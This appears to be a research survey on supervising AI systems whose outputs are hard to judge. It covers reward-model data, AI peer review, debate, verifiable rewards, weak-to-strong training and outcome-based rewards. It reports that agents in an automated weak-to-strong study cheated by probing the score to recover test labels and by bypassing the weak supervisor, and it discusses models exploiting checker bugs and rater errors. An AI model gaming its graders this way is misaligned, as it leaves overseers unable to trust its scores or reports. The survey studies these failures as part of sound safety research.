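Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, while 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times larger. The researchers also trained on discarded pairs with the labels reversed, and the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the discarded labels had been right as often as wrong, reversing them should not have helped, so many of them were probably backwards, at least by the standard of the benchmarks.

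The filtered data also seems to have reduced the influence of style. The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the correct answer when style favors it ("easy") and when style favors the wrong answer ("hard"). Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an earlier reward model, fell from 92.2 percent on the easy version to 47.8 percent on the hard one, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 97.0 to 86.5 percent. In the two-term model, Skywork's model has a much higher *a* relative to its *g*. These results cover questions with known answers, where labelers can use a search engine or a test run to correct their mistakes. The procedure helps less with outputs that are harder to check, such as a plan to reduce youth unemployment.

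### AI peer reviews and paid experts

Peer review is a hard judgment that specialists make as part of their work. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews with 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before authors submit them to journals. The 124 drafts ranged from mathematical models to qualitative studies. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the quality of the human reviews they received as high or very high, and former journal editors called the human reviews among the best they had seen.

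Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each draft, the first with only the draft and the instructions given to the experts, and the second with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI reviews with the human ones, and former editors of major journals compared a sample. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

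"Better" here mostly means that a judge preferred one review to the other, so the results are preference labels on hard outputs. King and Worthington took more precautions than most. The judges didn't know which review was which. GPT-5.5 listed the topics that mattered for each paper, such as its figures or its statistics, before it saw either review. To check whether GPT-5.5 favored AI prose, the researchers had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They also checked the claims in each review against the draft.

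These steps deal well with surface style, but less well with the difference between a thorough review and a correct one. Suppose an expert notices that a paper's central equation has the wrong sign, explains why this ruins the result, and says little else. An AI review misses the error but makes sensible comments on nine other topics. A judge who compares the two reviews topic by topic may favor the AI review on nine of the ten, even though only the expert's review would save the author from publishing a false result. The former editors could make the same mistake unless they found the error themselves. The method is partly defensible because rapidPeer had asked its reviewers to be comprehensive.

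The rate of incorrect claims is the closest the study comes to measuring accuracy, but it counts only false alarms, not the flaws a review missed. Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in each paper, so nobody could calculate what share of them either kind of review caught. Judges from a different company also give only limited protection, because models from different companies can overlook the same things, as the panel in *Beyond Consensus* did.

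Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal in which two editors, who didn't know who had written each review, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Researchers at CMU had expert scientists judge every point in a review, which makes it harder for weak points to go unnoticed in a review that is impressive overall. The researchers found that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 percent of papers. King and Worthington's study used newer models, which may explain much of the difference, but the measure of quality could matter as well.

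Good judges probably now prefer AI reviews to those of paid experts, and the AI reviews probably contain fewer mistakes. King and Worthington say they did not measure whether the papers improved, and it is still unclear whether AI reviews catch more of the errors that matter. Researchers could test this by planting serious errors in sound drafts and counting how many each kind of reviewer finds.

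### When the judge is much weaker than the system

Sandwiching needs experts who are more capable than the AI, so it lacks its top layer if an AI critic is already better than the experts who might check it. In August 2026, Irving debated the subject for 90 minutes at a conference called ILIAD III with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to the transcript by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began with a quick survey of their disagreements. Yudkowsky said that aligning systems far more capable than people was probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving raised a hand to signal strong disagreement.

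Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on several premises from earlier writings. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI abilities do not stop at the human level, noting that AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top Go professionals before far surpassing them. It also predicts that a system more capable than humans will pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, with lethal results. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learned to maximise their ratings perfectly would learn to exploit those errors. It also argues that people cannot check the plans of a system much smarter than they are, and that setting such systems against each other will fail because they will find ways to cooperate. That last premise is a direct objection to methods like debate, which rely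 on each model trying to expose the other.

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that no current method definitely works at scale and that evidence from today's models may not carry over to systems that people can no longer supervise. He compared a weak judge to a weak opponent at Go. A program that trains against a fixed opponent learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A model that trains against a fixed judge may likewise learn arguments that work only on that judge. Irving also said that models can't yet sustain an argument with each other for more than a few exchanges, so current experiments can't show how a long debate between very able systems would go.

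Where Irving differs is in treating these as research problems that people may be able to solve. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a post that Irving co-wrote at the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what debate would still need:

- a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, so that a model does not settle into a poor one or hold back
- a solution to obfuscated arguments
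- good judgments from the people involved

According to the post, developers with all of these could reward the behavior they want. Continued training during use would then be enough to keep a model's own goals aligned, but only where no single mistake is disastrous. Irving also thinks a model may not need perfect supervision. If it behaves well enough when it passes human level, it might help supervise its successors well, and each generation might correct the last. If the methods that work turn out to be two to ten times more expensive than those that don't, governments could arrange a temporary slowdown to give developers time to use them.

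Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens when the gap in ability between system and judge grows. The experiments so far give Irving some support, since more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often on the reading tasks. But those debaters were arguing about short stories, using quotations that anyone could understand, and they were not much more capable than their judges. In the Google DeepMind trial, the AI model was only seven points more accurate than a majority vote of ordinary people. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a much larger gap, where Irving's own Go example suggests that debate would fail unless the judge improves along with the system.

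Christiano, who proposed the debate method with Irving and has since joined OpenAI's board, takes a middle position. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he didn't think any single current approach had more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

Since no expert could score such a system's answers, Irving's organization, Resolution, plans to study the problem indirectly. Its researchers will try to prove, in simplified mathematical models, which methods of oversight fail as the system becomes more capable than its judge. They will also run small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle, much as Barnes did with two people, a physics problem and a judge who hadn't seen the problem.

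## Training without direct judgments of hard outputs

Even with a critique or a debate to help, somebody still has to judge a hard output. Developers can sometimes avoid that judgment by having a program check the answer, by training the model on other questions or on a weaker model's labels and hoping it generalises, or by waiting to see what happens when someone acts on the answer.

### Rewards from automatic checks

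Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. In slightly simplified form, the objective in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is to maximise

average of verify(y, y*) − β · D

Here y is the model's answer, y* is the reference answer, and verify returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a mathematics question, verify extracts the final number from y and compares it with y*. For code, it runs a set of tests. D measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving.

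The model usually attempts each problem several times. Suppose three of eight attempts pass, for an average reward of 0.375. One common method subtracts this average from each reward, leaving +0.625 for a pass and −0.375 for a failure, then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

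A failed test is strong evidence that a program is wrong, but a pass shows only that the tests found no fault. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls this one-sided verifiability. There may also be very few tests. MBPP, a collection of programming problems, has three per problem, while an extended version has roughly a hundred. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on the two versions and points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. This error is systematic, so further attempts only reinforce the wrong program.

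The checking program in RLVR can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes accepting wrong ones as the only way RLVR can fail. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that reliability differed by 41 points across widely used answer checkers, mostly because of how they handled spaces and line breaks. At least one checker also accepted some wrong answers depending on how large the numbers were. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) showed in controlled experiments that optimisation can find and exploit such bugs, and recommends testing a checker with many odd inputs before training.

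Even a perfect checker measures only what its author chose to check. A model gets the full reward even if it reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out, or writes a correct program that nobody else can read. To assess more than that, developers can have a language model apply a rubric, but training then again relies on a fallible judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can work despite many of such a judge's mistakes, but it evaluates the trained models with a better, still imperfect grader.

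### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker leaves much less room for error. In Lean, a widely used one, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, so fluency and confidence don't affect the result. But Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant to prove.

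In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof that settled number 728 in an online collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks whether a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! for infinitely many choices of a, b and n in which a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The wording required a and b to be at least a small fraction ε of n but set no upper limit, so b could equal n. In that case both sides are a!·n!, and the first always divides the second. Lean would accept a proof of the literal statement based on this case, although it is plainly not what Erdős wanted to know.

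The theorem that the two systems proved closes the loophole. In Nat Sothanaphan's write-up of the proof, a and b can be at most (1 − ε)n, and a + b must exceed n by an amount between two chosen multiples of log n. Lean verified the proof, but people had to decide whether the theorem was a fair reading of the question.

That still saves a lot of work, since reading a theorem of a few lines is much easier than checking a long proof. The saving is less certain if a developer uses a language model to translate thousands of textbook problems into Lean for training. A mistranslated problem may have a trivial proof, and the model being trained would then earn a reward for finding it.

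### Learning from easier questions

No program can check most medical or legal advice this way. Developers might instead collect labels only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that what the model learns also works on harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. For example, they trained models on high school questions and tested them on college ones. They measured success as

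(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is a model's score on the hard questions after training on easy data, no data or hard data. If the untrained model scores 50 percent, training on hard data raises this to 60 and training on easy data raises it to 58, then easy data recovers 80 percent of the gain. Hase and colleagues usually found between 70 and 100 percent. Easy data could even be the better choice when hard data cost more or had more mistakes in its labels.

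Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch model from educational testing to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on answers from thousands of language models. They then trained models on one level at a time and found that the models improved most on neighbouring levels. The gains shrank as the gap between the training and test levels widened, and sometimes the models did worse than before training. The training sets were small, from about 76 to 1,200 questions, so more data might have helped.

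The two studies also mean different things by "hard". Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues found that such measures have little to do with which questions models get wrong. Questions that are hard for people may therefore include many that are easy for models. Human difficulty matters more to developers who depend on human labels, because it determines which questions people can label well, and this favors the optimistic result of Hase and colleagues. But the results of Kordi and colleagues are a warning about questions that are hard for both people and models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already seen something similar in chess, where training on easy puzzles improved their models on average but did not help with the hardest ones.

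The form of the question matters too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simple planning problems helped models solve more complex ones of the same form, but hardly helped when the same procedure appeared in a different form. A model trained on tidy exam cases might therefore improve on longer ones without getting better at answering a patient's rambling message.

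### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong training uses the hard questions themselves, with labels from a supervisor who is often wrong. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new questions.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
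3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find its ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, the student's is 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

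The student can outperform its supervisor because it may have already learned the relevant knowledge from earlier training on text, so the labels only need to indicate which task to perform. In the original experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that favored the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 percent. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting human preferences between chatbot answers, the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" labels for that task were themselves preference labels, so even a PGR of 1 would have meant only that the student predicted raters' preferences as well as it could.

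More recent methods recover much more on questions with checkable answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal activity, whether each of its labels was right. They then trained stronger models only on the labels most likely to be right. In one set of experiments, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which was itself right on 52.6 percent of multiple-choice questions, supervised one with 14 billion. The last column gives the PGR that follows from the published accuracies:

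| What the larger model trained on | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.4% | 0.78 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 |
| Most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 1.00 |

PGR can be high even if the student has learned nothing from the supervisor, as the first row shows. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring gains relative to the untrained student's score, and by that measure the random labels recovered 87 percent. Their filter needs some questions with known answers, although these can come from another dataset, and it works less well when the task changes form, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also uses the supervisor's internal activity, which a developer can't read in a human rater.

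AI systems can now search for such methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions and see the resulting PGR as often as they liked, so they changed the answer to a single test question and used the change in the score to work out the correct label. On the programming data, they ran the code to find out which solutions worked, so they no longer needed the weak supervisor.

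### Errors that a student can copy

A student's accuracy depends on which questions its supervisor gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions about drug doses and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, about four in five labels are right on every kind of question. A student that learns the general pattern will approach 100 percent accuracy, because nothing in a question predicts that its label is wrong. But suppose the 200 wrong labels are exactly those on questions about patients with kidney disease. The words "kidney disease" then predict the wrong label perfectly, and a student that fits the labels will reproduce every mistake and stay at 80 percent accuracy, the same as its supervisor.

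Burns and colleagues confirmed this with artificial errors. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels they learned from. Students improved very little when the experiment let them reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's opinion into each question, so the student only had to repeat it, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

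In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. That is encouraging, but the supervisors were small language models with odd mistakes that a larger model was unlikely to learn. Language models train on vast amounts of human writing, so future ones may be very good at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong. A preference for longer or more confident answers would be especially easy to copy, because length and confidence are visible in the text.

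In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a version of this for simple linear students. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student filters out any error it can't represent, so the result depends on whether it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. They also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't always reveal which case applies. The developer needs some correct labels, though often only a few.

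Supervisors also make more mistakes that students copy when the material is unfamiliar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on clean photographs and had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student ended up worse than its supervisor. They compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows that the student's advantage tends to shrink, and can disappear, when a minority group's share of the data differs between the supervisor's training set and the student's. The hard outputs that developers most want labelled are often unfamiliar in these ways.

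### Rewards from delayed outcomes

A developer can also base the reward on what happens after a model's output is used. Suppose a model writes treatment plans for rheumatoid arthritis, doctors use them, and six months later the developer scores each plan by how much pain the patient has and whether anything went badly wrong. A rater's preference for warmth or tidy headings no longer affects the score directly.

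The drawback is delay, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the scores arrive. The scores are still useful for training a reward model, but the new model may write plans unlike any that patients have tried. Developers could use an earlier sign, such as a blood test after six weeks, but a treatment can improve the sign without helping the patient. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, begun in the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

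Outcomes also depend on who receives each plan. Suppose plan A helps 90 percent of patients with mild disease and 50 percent of those with severe disease, while plan B helps 80 and 40 percent. Doctors think of A as the stronger treatment, so they give it to 800 severe patients and 200 mild ones, and do the reverse with B:

| | Mild patients helped | Severe patients helped | All patients helped |
|---|---|---|---|
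| Plan A | 180 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 58% |
| Plan B | 640 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 72% |

Plan A is better for both mild and severe patients but looks 14 points worse overall, an effect known as confounding. A model trained on the overall figures would learn to recommend B. It could also raise its average reward by referring its sickest users elsewhere. The developer could adjust for severity, but only if someone had recorded it, and other differences between the patients might remain. Assigning the plans at random removes the problem on average. If each plan had equal numbers of mild and severe patients, A would help 70 percent and B 60 percent.

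Random assignment means giving some patients the worse plan to find out which one it is. If plan A seriously harms 1 percent of patients and plan B harms 2 percent, a trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. By then, B will have harmed about 23 more people than A. Stopping the trial early if the results are clear would spare some of them. But there is no good reason to wait for trial results to catch a mistake that a pharmacist could spot by reading the plan, such as methotrexate prescribed daily instead of weekly.

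### One treatment plan, three methods

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a model for a treatment plan. She has mild kidney disease and hopes to become pregnant next year. The model suggests methotrexate once a week, folic acid, regular blood tests and a review after three months. The dose is right, but methotrexate can cause serious birth defects, and her kidney disease makes side effects more likely.

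| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | The plan has none of the errors on the developer's list | The list is complete, or the plan suits this patient |
| Generalization | The model does well on hard cases with known answers | The model is right about this case |
| Delayed outcomes | One kind of plan works better on average, if the developer assigned plans at random | What this patient would have experienced on another plan |

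An automatic check could compare the dose with a drug reference and flag the kidney disease, if her records include it. It would miss the pregnancy problem unless someone had written a rule for it and the program could recognise an ordinary sentence saying that she hopes to become pregnant.

Relying on generalization might work better here. A model that learned from simple cases to account for how each drug affects a patient's plans could do the same in a complicated one. The developer would still need specialists to work out the answers to some complicated cases to check whether it does. Good results on the simple cases would be weak evidence if those cases rarely involved women who wanted children.

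Outcomes could reveal a danger that neither the developer nor the specialists had thought of, but only after some patients had suffered from it. What they reveal also depends on what the developer measures. This plan would get a good six-month pain score if it controlled her arthritis, even if the drug harmed a pregnancy that began in the eighth month. Even with perfect information about both risks, someone has to decide how much pain is worth enduring for a safer pregnancy. She should make that choice herself, so a good plan would have explained it to her before recommending the drug.
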